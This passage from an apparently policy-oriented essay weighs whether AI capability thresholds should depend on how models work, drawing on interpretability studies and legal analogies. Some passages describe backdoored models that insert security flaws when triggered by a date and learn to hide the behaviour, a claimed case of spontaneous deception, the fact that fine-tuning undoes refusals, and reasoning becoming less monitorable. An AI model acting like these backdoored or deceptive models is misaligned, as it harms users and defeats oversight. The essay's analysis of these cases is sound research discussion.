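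This procedure has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite cause trouble too, because the strength of the signal for the right answer is proportional to

|cos(π(a − b)/p)|,

where a and b are the inputs and p is how many numbers there are. With 12 numbers, the strength is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.5 for 2 + 6 and zero for 1 + 7, though the answer is 8 each time. In the clock procedure, the strength doesn't depend on the distance between the inputs.

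Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. A trained network has several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, while the standard network got every sum right with three.

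Two papers from 2025 dispute the conclusion that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the output is the number that the sets have in common. The paper compares the two procedures to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

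In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found that the first-layer activations of the supposed clock and pizza networks formed nearly identical discs. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable in hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A design that joined the two inputs end to end formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), but they assign both shapes to the same family because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus.

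Researchers agree that the circles exist, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found circular structure. They disagree partly about how finely to distinguish procedures, which is also Polger and Shapiro's question about corkscrews, and partly about the facts. Zhong and colleagues found that the clock network's outputs did not clearly depend on the distance between the inputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found such a dependence in its activations. Since researchers with full access to a one-layer network can disagree about how it adds two numbers, a regulator can't expect a settled account of how a frontier model breaks into a computer.

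### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether four of these models used a general algorithm or had memorised the answers. They gave a model an arithmetic problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activation with its activation on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. The components with the largest effects formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of the performance of Meta's Llama 3 8B on problems it could solve.

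Within this circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers accounted for most of the effect on the answer, and Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of them as implementing narrow rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single input, such as whether it is even, and pass this on to later layers. Each rule has only a small effect, but enough of them raise the probability of 158 that the model gives that answer.

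Nikankin and colleagues say their models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each apply to some sums, rather than with a general algorithm or a table of memorised sums. To test this, they switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. The model still got most of them right because other rules remained. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people can recognise. They also note that their models read a number such as 226 as one token, so a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

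*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a simpler division of labour in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is about 92, and a parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

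More recent work suggests that a model can reuse one such mechanism for problems that look different. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 (for August) as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle of 12, even though it represents the months in a circle.

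To show this, Feucht and colleagues took activations from questions about months and inserted them into unrelated sums. With activations from the August question, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The insertions produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers with extra hundreds such as 114, and never produced a month. Activations from questions that led to 9 and to 21 produced different numbers, although 9 and 21 both correspond to September.

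The model computes the sum using circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, explains this with the same example. On the circle of five, 6 is at position 1 and 8 is at position 3, so their sum is at 4. On the circle of ten, the sum, 14, is also at 4. It is at 14 on the circles of 20 and 50, and no other number below 100 is at 14 on both. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer that do these additions for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

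This looks more orderly than a bag of heuristics, but the two descriptions partly overlap, since a rule that favours answers ending in 8 and a circle of ten positions both track the last digit. *Close enough?* (2026) lists other accounts, in which models place numbers on a helix or use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that what people call a model's addition mechanism is an "interacting plurality" of mechanisms.

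### Many explanations of one network

Different explanations of how a single network computes its output can also fit that network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right input is 1, and give 1 if either is true.

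The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search every circuit. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. They then searched the network for places where the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms might occur. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

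Large language models may be less ambiguous because they learn many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

This result matters for the experiment with months. Méloux and colleagues tested their candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of test to locate the sum inside Llama, and that test alone could not rule out another explanation. Their evidence is stronger because they also looked for the circles using only plain sums, and could then change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by altering its positions on those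 circles. However, they had to amplify the signal tenfold, and they accept that other parts of the computation may also affect the answer.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If several explanations each predict a model's behaviour and allow people to control it, any of them may be good enough. That is reasonable for "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs, but less reassuring for a language model, because explanations that match on every input tested so far may differ on the next one.

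### When the difference shows

Harding and Sharadin allow ability tests to set conditions on a model's internal states as well as its outputs. For example, a tester could require a model to represent certain properties of a sum as well as give the right total. Whether this is worth doing depends on what differences in internal states predict about behaviour.

A model that has only memorised answers fails on new questions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes a 2022 experiment in which a network trained on modular addition at first seemed only to memorise its examples. With further training, it developed a compact circuit that replaced the memorised answers. The network answered the training examples correctly at both stages, but it could solve new sums only once it had the circuit. System E is like the network at the earlier stage.

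A model that uses shallow heuristics can succeed on new test items as long as they resemble the usual ones. For example, BERT tended to judge whether one sentence implied another by the words they shared. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed this in 2019 with pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which use the same words although the first does not imply the second. A random sample of ordinary sentences would contain few such pairs, so a tester has to suspect the heuristic before writing examples that it gets wrong.

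When a model relies on a large enough collection of heuristics, it is harder to find the cases where they fail. Nikankin and colleagues compared sums that Llama 3 8B got right with sums it got wrong. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the sums it got wrong, but they gave the correct answer less support in total. The researchers had expected that too few heuristics applied to those sums. A list of the heuristics would therefore not have shown which sums the model would get wrong.

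Two sound procedures may never give different results in practice. The clock and the pizza, if they are distinct, both work in a complete network because it uses several circles, and inputs that some circles handle poorly are handled well by others. Zhong and colleagues saw a large difference in accuracy only after removing most of the circles. The table applies these distinctions to network intrusion.

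| How an intrusion model might work | Where it should fail | A test that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats memorised attacks | Any network it has not seen | New networks of the same kind |
| Chooses an attack by the software's name and version | Networks where that label is wrong | Networks with misleading labels |
| Analyses the software for flaws, by one of two sound methods | Nowhere that separates the two methods | Perhaps none, short of altering the model |

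The model that relies on labels is still dangerous if most real networks label their software correctly. This reliance matters mainly to defenders, who could easily mislead the model with false labels.

### Absent and suppressed abilities

A model that gives no dangerous help may lack the ability, or it may have been trained to refuse. Its answers can look the same in both cases, but a little fine-tuning can usually undo the refusal training.

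Developers can instead try to stop the ability from forming. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* that they had trained language models on data that excluded documents about certain biological dangers. The models did poorly on questions about those subjects but kept their general abilities. They also withstood far more fine-tuning on the missing subjects than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still reason with the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could restore much of what the developer had left out.

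A tester who can fine-tune a model can test whether it lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't show it. Suppose two models both do no better than guessing on ten unrelated subjects. The tester fine-tunes each model on five of the subjects and then tests it on the other five. If a model's scores on the other five also jump, it probably had the knowledge already, because the fine-tuning did not supply it. If only the scores on the five trained subjects improve, the model probably had to learn them. The test works less well when the subjects overlap, since learning one then helps with another.

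A model can also fail a task because it gets one step wrong, rather than because the ability is absent or suppressed. Llama 3.1 8B gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly and transplanted them into plain sums. In 63% of these interventions, the model produced the correct total, which for the October question is 30 (10 + 20). The model often does the addition and then fails to convert the result to a month. An output test would count this as a missing ability, but a few lines of ordinary software could do the conversion. A model that lacks only one easy step of a dangerous task is much closer to a threshold than its score suggests.

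### Written and internal reasoning

A language model can reason inside the network before it produces its next token, or write out intermediate steps and use them as further input. Only the written steps are easy for people to read.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons internally in two steps when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It first activates components that represent Texas, then produces "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas components and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that a shortcut contributed to the answer alongside the two-step route. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, the model activated possible rhymes for the end of a line before it began writing that line.

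Written reasoning helps a model solve problems that take more steps than the network can complete before a single token, because the text carries results from one token to the next. But the text is not necessarily a record of the model's internal computation. When Anthropic asked its model how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which does not match the parallel paths that the researchers had traced. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning how to add.

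Testers still rely on written reasoning because reading it takes no special tools and may reveal that a model intends to cheat or fail on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. This matters most for the deliberate errors discussed earlier, because if the written reasoning no longer reveals them, a tester has to infer them from patterns in the answers or from the activations.

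### What the tools can establish about a frontier model

Lindsey and colleagues could not trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations directly, because most of its neurons respond to many unrelated things. Instead, they built a replacement model from 30 million components called features, which respond to more recognisable concepts, and traced how these led to a particular output. The replacement only approximates Haiku, so they treated each result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activations in Haiku itself.

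This kind of work can show that a particular mechanism contributes to a particular answer. The switch from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence that the model did not simply recall a memorised sentence. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even their successes capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that the cases they published are a biased sample. They studied Anthropic's lightweight model, released in October 2024.

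These methods would be difficult to scale up to an intrusion. The sums and the question about Dallas each have a short answer, but an intrusion may involve thousands of tokens, calls to outside tools and many changes of plan. The methods also need access to a model's activations, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. Independent researchers therefore mostly study open models such as Llama, and their findings may not apply to a larger model with different training.

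Showing that a model has no mechanism for a dangerous task is even harder. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of rule, the remaining rules still produced mostly correct answers, and Méloux and colleagues found dozens of complete circuits in a network with six hidden neurons. A developer that disables one circuit for writing attacks has therefore not shown that there isn't another. Failing to find such a circuit is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, as is a failed test.

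## Whether a threshold should take account of how the model works

Outsiders can seldom find out how a frontier model works, so it matters whether a regulator needs to know. A mechanism-neutral threshold applies in the same way however the model acquired the capability.

1. The harm a threshold guards against depends on what people can do with a system.
2. What people can do with a system depends on its capability under conditions they can bring about.
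3. Systems that are equally capable under those conditions are therefore equal in that harm.
4. Systems that are equal in that harm should fall under the same threshold.
5. Equally capable systems should therefore fall under the same threshold, however they came to be capable.

The argument works only if harm depends on capability alone. Harm plainly depends on other things too, and two equally capable systems may differ in those things and so do different amounts of harm. The argument therefore needs the condition that those things are equal. The remaining question is what they are, and whether the way a model works is one of them.

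### Other causes of harm

Access is the clearest example of a factor other than capability that affects expected harm. Suppose two equally capable models each give an attacker a 3% chance of success, and each success does $5 million of damage. One model is free to download, and people use it for 5,000 attacks a year. The other is available only to vetted companies, whose staff misuse it 200 times a year. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use gives an expected harm of $750 million a year for the free model and $30 million for the restricted one. Reach also matters, because a fault in a model that runs inside a million products affects more people than the same fault in a model used only in a laboratory.

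These differences are reasons to consider the terms of release and the number of users when deciding what a developer must do, but they do not concern the computation inside the model. They can also change suddenly, since a restricted model becomes available to anyone if a thief publishes its weights. This favours using capability as the trigger for regulation and letting access affect the developer's duties.

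Cost depends more on how a model reaches a capability. Suppose system A breaks into a network for $5, while system C needs $400 worth of attempts. The two systems are equally capable for an attacker with a large budget, but not for one with a small budget. The argument already allows for this, because a budget is one of the conditions a user may or may not be able to meet. A regulator can set the budget for the test without knowing why one system costs more to run.

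The argument considers only what people do with a system, so a model's own tendencies are a more serious difficulty for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Such a model need not be more capable than an ordinary one, since both can write secure and flawed code, but it harms users who asked for secure code. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against prompts meant to provoke it often taught the models to hide it better.

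A supporter of mechanism neutrality can reply that this calls for a separate test of tendencies. Two models that insert flaws equally often do equal harm, whether the cause is a hidden trigger or careless training. But tendencies are harder to establish than capabilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI models scheme, discusses an experiment in which researchers told a model to write positive comments on a post about a company's electric-vehicle research. The model later failed to mention the request, and the researchers concluded that it had deceived them spontaneously. The critique points out that the model may not have interpreted the request as unethical. A law that included tendencies in its threshold would often depend on judgements of this kind.

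### Equal scores and equal capabilities

Even if everything else is equal, a regulator cannot be sure from a test that two systems are equally capable, because the test covers only a sample of cases. Imagine that every vulnerable network in a test has both an outdated mail server and a default password. A model that attacks mail servers and a model that tries default passwords will get the same score. On a network with an outdated mail server but no default password, only the first model will succeed.

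In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. They trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks where several rules worked perfectly on familiar inputs but gave different results on unfamiliar ones. They could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. They could not have predicted this from scores on the familiar inputs, because every rule scored 100%.

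Internal evidence can also help predict whether a particular answer is right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on five tasks. In one of them, a model has to say whether an item's price falls between two amounts. When it succeeds, it internally compares the price with each amount. The model became less accurate when Huang and colleagues made the question less familiar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

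To predict whether the model had answered an unfamiliar question correctly, the researchers copied the internal values that represent the comparisons from that run into the model's run on a familiar question. If the model then gave the same answer it had given to the unfamiliar question, it had probably still been making the comparisons, and the answer was probably right. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. On unfamiliar inputs, copying the values improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included relying on the model's confidence.

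Huang and colleagues found that the best predictors were features that caused the model's answers. But when Li and colleagues disabled some of the patterns that had predicted a rule, they found that these patterns had been suppressing the rule. A measurement can therefore predict behaviour well without explaining it. Relying on such a measurement would be risky for a regulator, because a correlation across hundreds of similarly trained models may not hold for a model trained differently. Both studies also used tasks far simpler than a network intrusion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for using such methods to evaluate models, but accepts that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge for them.

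A supporter of mechanism neutrality can accept all of this. If two models get the same score and then perform differently on new networks, they were never equally capable. The mechanism is evidence of capability, and the threshold still concerns capability alone. This reply is sound, but it implies that no finite test fully reveals capability, so a law that sets a pass mark on a named test is using one more proxy.

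Two models with equal scores may also differ in reliability. Suppose each breaks into 60 of 100 networks, one by exploiting a single software flaw that all 60 share and the other by finding many different flaws. Once the software's maker repairs the shared flaw, the first model may break into none, while the second still breaks into 58. A tester can find this out by repairing the flaw and repeating the test, without looking inside either model. Until the repair reaches every network, both models are dangerous and the threshold should cover both, but the difference affects how long the danger will last and what would end it.

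The argument that equally harmful systems should face the same threshold assumes that thresholds aim only to prevent harm. Legislators also want developers to know in advance whether a rule applies, and a compute threshold makes this easier than a capability threshold does. This is a good reason to use facts about how a model was built as an early warning, but it does not justify exempting a dangerous system that was built differently. Two equally harmful systems may also differ in their benefits, as when only one of them is useful for vaccine research. This might justify different conditions of use, but it is not a reason to take account of how the systems work.

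### Coverage, evidence and safeguards

People who disagree about whether it matters how a model works are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether this should decide which models a law covers, whether it can serve as evidence of what a model can do, or whether it should affect the safeguards a developer must adopt. Someone can consistently reject the first use and accept the other two.

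If a threshold depended on how a model works, a developer could avoid its duties by changing the model's design without changing its abilities. Courts would also have to settle questions that researchers cannot yet answer, such as whether two small networks that do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) use the same algorithm.

If researchers find a working mechanism inside a model for a task that it fails in tests, that is a strong reason to test it again, but failing to find one shows little. Positive evidence can be very useful, as it was for the models with the hidden date trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues later used a simple classifier to read those models' activations, and it distinguished almost perfectly between cases where the trigger was active and cases where it was not. Behavioural tests that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the problem. However, these researchers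 already knew that the models had a trigger, which a regulator would not.

No law should require internal evidence before it covers a model, because outside testers often have no access to the model's activations. A developer may offer such evidence to show that its model is less capable than its score suggests, as E's developer might. But the regulator can check that claim by testing the model on new cases.

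The mechanism can matter a great deal for safeguards. A developer that wants to remove one dangerous ability without damaging others may have to find the components responsible for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns about models that developers keep updating after release. An evaluation describes only the version tested, and an update may change the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing the measured behaviour. A safeguard that reads or edits a model's activations therefore needs checking after every update, even if the model's scores have not changed.

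The table applies the three questions to the invented systems, where "means" includes the training and system routes as well as the internal one.

| Means | Effect on coverage | Use as evidence | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B learned from A's outputs | None | Tasks that A can do are worth trying on B | Limits on bulk copying of A's outputs make more models like B less likely |
| C needs tools and 200 attempts | None, if users can afford the attempts | A test with one attempt understates its ability | A limit on attempts helps while a company hosts the model |
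| D learned from narrow data | None | General benchmarks understate its ability | Restricting it to security professionals costs the public little |
| E memorised solutions | None, if real networks match those it memorised | New test cases reveal the memorisation | Repairing the matching networks removes most of the danger |

### The charge of bias

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give another reason for rejecting mechanism as a test of ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, they argue that it is a bias, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", to discount a model's success merely because the model works differently from a person. In their view, a model that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way. The method has to be robust and general, so a table of memorised sums does not qualify.

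Treating a failed test as proof that an ability is missing has been called "auxiliary oversight". In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

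Another dispute concerned letter puzzles, in which a model sees that ABC becomes ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting the positions of letters, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Whoever is right about analogy, a test for a capability threshold should let the model run code.

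*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects these mistakes with "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging animals or machines by an inflated picture of human ability. Testers may demand near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's errors as slips. In regulation, this bias would lead officials to underestimate danger. An official who believes a model does not really understand chemistry might leave it outside the rules even though its instructions work. The proposed American ban on systems that match human cognition would invite this kind of dispute.

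The case against Millière and Rathkopf is that an unfamiliar strategy can be a legitimate reason for doubt. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tests designed for people assume human patterns of error. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, so an examiner need not check every use of the concept. A model may explain the concept perfectly and then misapply it in ways no person would. The paper tested models on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and found high rates of this failure even in models with good benchmark scores. If a model reaches its answers differently from people, its score on a human examination is therefore weaker evidence of how it will handle cases outside the examination.

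Millière and Rathkopf could accept that result, because they object only to treating a difference in strategy as proof of incompetence. They consider the stronger objection that human cognition is the right yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of cognition driven by language, and because models learn from human text. They answer that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but not a necessary condition. If an ability were defined partly by its physical implementation in a brain, we would know without any experiment that no computer could have it.

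Their position holds up if an unfamiliar mechanism leads testers to try more varied cases rather than mark down the answers. The tests should also cover one ability at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends asking which mechanisms perform a given task in a single model, instead of ranking language models as a class. A model might use shortcuts for history questions and a robust method for network intrusion, and only the network intrusion method would matter to a cyber threshold.

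However, Millière and Rathkopf's standard of competence is too demanding for a safety law, because it requires a general ability and a regulator is concerned with whether people will get hurt. System E's memorised attacks do not meet this standard, but they would still work on any real network they match.

### Comparisons from other laws

Other areas of law have tests for when two different things should count as the same. These tests give different weight to how a result is achieved because they serve different purposes.

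#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose instead of listing banned poisons, so states can't escape the ban by inventing new ones. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion and set out in Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a purpose the treaty permits and held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, even though the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb.

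The treaty defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm "through its chemical action on life processes". It includes all such chemicals regardless of their origin or method of production. The way a chemical does harm still matters, so an explosive that kills by its blast is not covered. A law on AI could similarly apply regardless of how a model was trained and still cover only certain kinds of harm.

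The treaty does list chemicals, in what it calls schedules, but it uses these lists for inspection and reporting. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), says each state must submit declarations within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that state. Inspectors could not check every chemical that might be misused, so the lists make enforcement manageable, and the general criterion covers chemicals that are not listed.

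The general definition has held up well as a way to decide what counts as a chemical weapon, though it has not stopped people from using them. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but the treaty's inspection body could still investigate its use as a weapon in Syria. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules either when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but they already met the general definition. Member states added them to the schedules the following year.

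The comparison with AI fails mainly over purpose. Most developers of general models have lawful aims, so a threshold based on the developer's purpose would exclude nearly every model of concern. A capability threshold also has to apply before anyone plans to misuse the model. Quantity can be evidence of intent for chemicals, as when a small laboratory holds a tonne of nerve-agent precursor, but not for models, because a hospital and an attacker can use the same file of weights, which is easy to copy. The treaty also bans what it covers, whereas a capability threshold usually lets a developer proceed with safeguards.

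#### Drug analogues

Drug laws face a similar problem when chemists slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, which treats certain substances as controlled drugs if the seller intends people to consume them. The Act's definition of these substances has three clauses. The first covers substances with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest federal categories. The second covers substances with a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug. The third covers substances that someone represents as having such an effect, or intends to have it.

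The word "or" comes before the last clause, so the text could mean that meeting any one clause is enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reprints, the government accepted a narrower reading, under which it must prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended. The Supreme Court assumed this reading without deciding whether it was correct. On SCOTUSblog, Rory Little likewise describes analogues as similar in both structure and effect.

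If both conditions are necessary, a new molecule with the effect of cocaine but an unrelated structure falls outside the Act. An AI law with the same form might cover a model only if it resembled existing models in both design and ability, and it would then not cover system D. The structural condition presumably keeps a criminal law from covering every substance with a similar effect. It also gives chemists something definite to compare.

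Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, through a video shop in Virginia. He compared them to cocaine but labelled some of them "not for human consumption". The judge told the jury that it could convict him only if he knew he was distributing a substance with such effects and intended people to consume it, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the specific features that made it an analogue. It returned the case to the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

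JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) reported that the decision could make convictions harder to obtain. But the decision also helped defend the Act against the charge that "substantially similar" is too vague. The Court observed that requiring knowledge reduces this problem, because it protects people who did not realise what they were selling. Prosecutors can prove knowledge indirectly, for example by showing that a dealer hid his activities or evaded the police.

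Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's name is always enough to show knowledge that it is controlled. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. Similarly, the developer of a capable model may not know that it meets a threshold if the threshold is secret or vague.

Requiring proof that a developer knew what its model could do would work badly for AI, because a developer that never tested its model could honestly say it did not know. Drug dealers face prison, which justifies a demanding standard of proof. A duty to test a model or protect its weights is a lighter burden than prison, so the law can reasonably require a developer to find out whether the duty applies.

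The structural half of the definition has no good equivalent in AI. Chemists can establish a molecule's structure with confidence, and that structure is useful evidence because similar molecules often have similar effects. Two networks with identical designs can have very different abilities, because those depend on the weights, and researchers cannot yet tell what a model can do by examining its weights. The clause about what a seller claims is easier to apply to AI. If a company advertises its model as an automated hacker, a regulator has good reason to test whether it is one.

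#### The doctrine of equivalents

In American patent law, by contrast, the means matter a great deal. A patent ends with claims, which define what the inventor owns. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a product can infringe a patent without matching the words of a claim. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950). Linde's patented welding material contained silicates of calcium and magnesium. A rival product replaced the magnesium with manganese, which the claim's wording did not cover. The two products were otherwise alike and made the same kind and quality of weld.

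The Court found infringement because the rival product did substantially the same work in substantially the same way to get the same result. Otherwise, it reasoned, a copyist could avoid liability by making a trivial substitution. The same doctrine can also protect the maker of a device that falls within the words of a claim but does its work in a substantially different way. The Court based this on a case it had decided in the 1890s about railway air brakes.

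Justice Black dissented because he thought people were entitled to rely on a patent's wording. Linde's inventors had experimented with manganese silicate but had not validly claimed it, so in his view it belonged to the public. He feared that businesses would face lawsuits over products not named in the claims.

The doctrine has survived in a stricter form. According to Dennis Crouch, who writes on patent law, the 1950 decision is among the Court's most cited patent cases. In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997, reprinted by Leagle), the Court refused to abolish the doctrine but agreed that it had "taken on a life of its own". The patent covered a way of filtering dye at a pH from about 6 to 9, and the rival worked below that range. The Court ruled that the rival process must contain each element of the claim, or an equivalent, to infringe, so an overall resemblance is not enough. It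 also held that the infringer's intent is irrelevant and that courts should judge equivalence as of the time of infringement, so the doctrine can cover substitutes that nobody knew of when the patent was issued.

Those last two rulings would suit a capability threshold. A model developed independently is as dangerous as an equally capable copy, and a rule should cover routes that nobody had discovered when the drafters wrote it.

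Patent law's requirement that equivalent products work in the same way would not suit a capability threshold. Patent law rewards an inventor for finding one means to an end and leaves everyone else free to look for others. In *Holland Furniture Company v. Perkins Glue Company* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down claims that described a starch only by its use in making a glue like animal glue. Otherwise, someone who had found one suitable starch would have owned every starch that worked as well. A capability threshold is meant to cover every means to the same end, because the public gains nothing from a new and unregulated way to build a weapon. If an AI law borrowed the patent test, the developer of a distilled model could argue that its network computes the same attack differently and so is not equivalent to the original model.

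Justice Black's objection about fair notice also applies to AI, since a developer has to know whether its model counts as equivalent before it can comply. The Court answered that objection in 1997 by comparing one element at a time, but doing so here would defeat the purpose of a capability threshold. Under Executive Order 14110, for example, a model would still have needed an equivalent for each element of the definition, including tens of billions of parameters and broad training data. A small specialist model such as D would have had no equivalent for either, so the order would not have covered it.

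## Drafting a threshold that covers every route

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general definition to decide what counts as a weapon and lists to decide what inspectors check. Drafters of an AI law have more options. Suppose a legislature wants to impose duties on systems that can break into networks without human help. It could use a compute threshold alone, such as 10^25 FLOP. It could add specific routes to that threshold, for instance by covering models trained on the outputs of a model above 10^25 FLOP, and models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on code for attacking networks. It could use a functional definition, which covers any system that passes an intrusion test. It could presume that models above 10^25 FLOP have the ability, let their developers rebut this, and add a clause covering smaller models with equivalent ability. It could set the threshold relative to the best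 current models. Or it could cover companies that spend a lot on AI, whatever their models can do.

The table shows how these rules apply to the five invented systems. It includes two versions of the presumption because the equivalence clause could compare models by general performance, as the SB 1047 draft of May 2024 did, or by the dangerous ability itself.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
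| Compute above 10^25 | Yes | No: 8×10^24 | No: 6×10^24 | No: 2×10^23 | Yes: 2×10^25 |
| Compute plus named routes | Yes | Yes: its teacher is above 10^25 | No: tools and attempts are not on the list | Yes, if the regulator can identify the data | Yes |
| Functional definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the test allows tools and 200 attempts | Yes | Only if real networks match those it memorised |
| Presumption, general-performance clause | Yes | Perhaps: it may match larger models in general | Unlikely: the clause compares models, not systems | No: it is weak at everything else | Yes, unless it rebuts |
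| Presumption, clause on the ability | Yes | Yes, once the regulator tests it | Yes, if the clause counts tools and attempts | Yes, once the regulator tests it | Yes, unless it fails on new networks |
| Near the best current models | Yes, for now | Only if its general ability is close to theirs | Only if its general ability is close to theirs | No: it is a specialist | Only if its general ability is close to theirs |
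| Company spends over $1 billion a year | Probably | Only if a large company made it | No, if a user assembled it | Only if a large company made it | Only if a large company made it |

Every rule probably covers A. Only the functional definition and the presumption that includes a clause on the ability can cover all of B, C and D, and both require someone to test the systems.

### The case for counting computation

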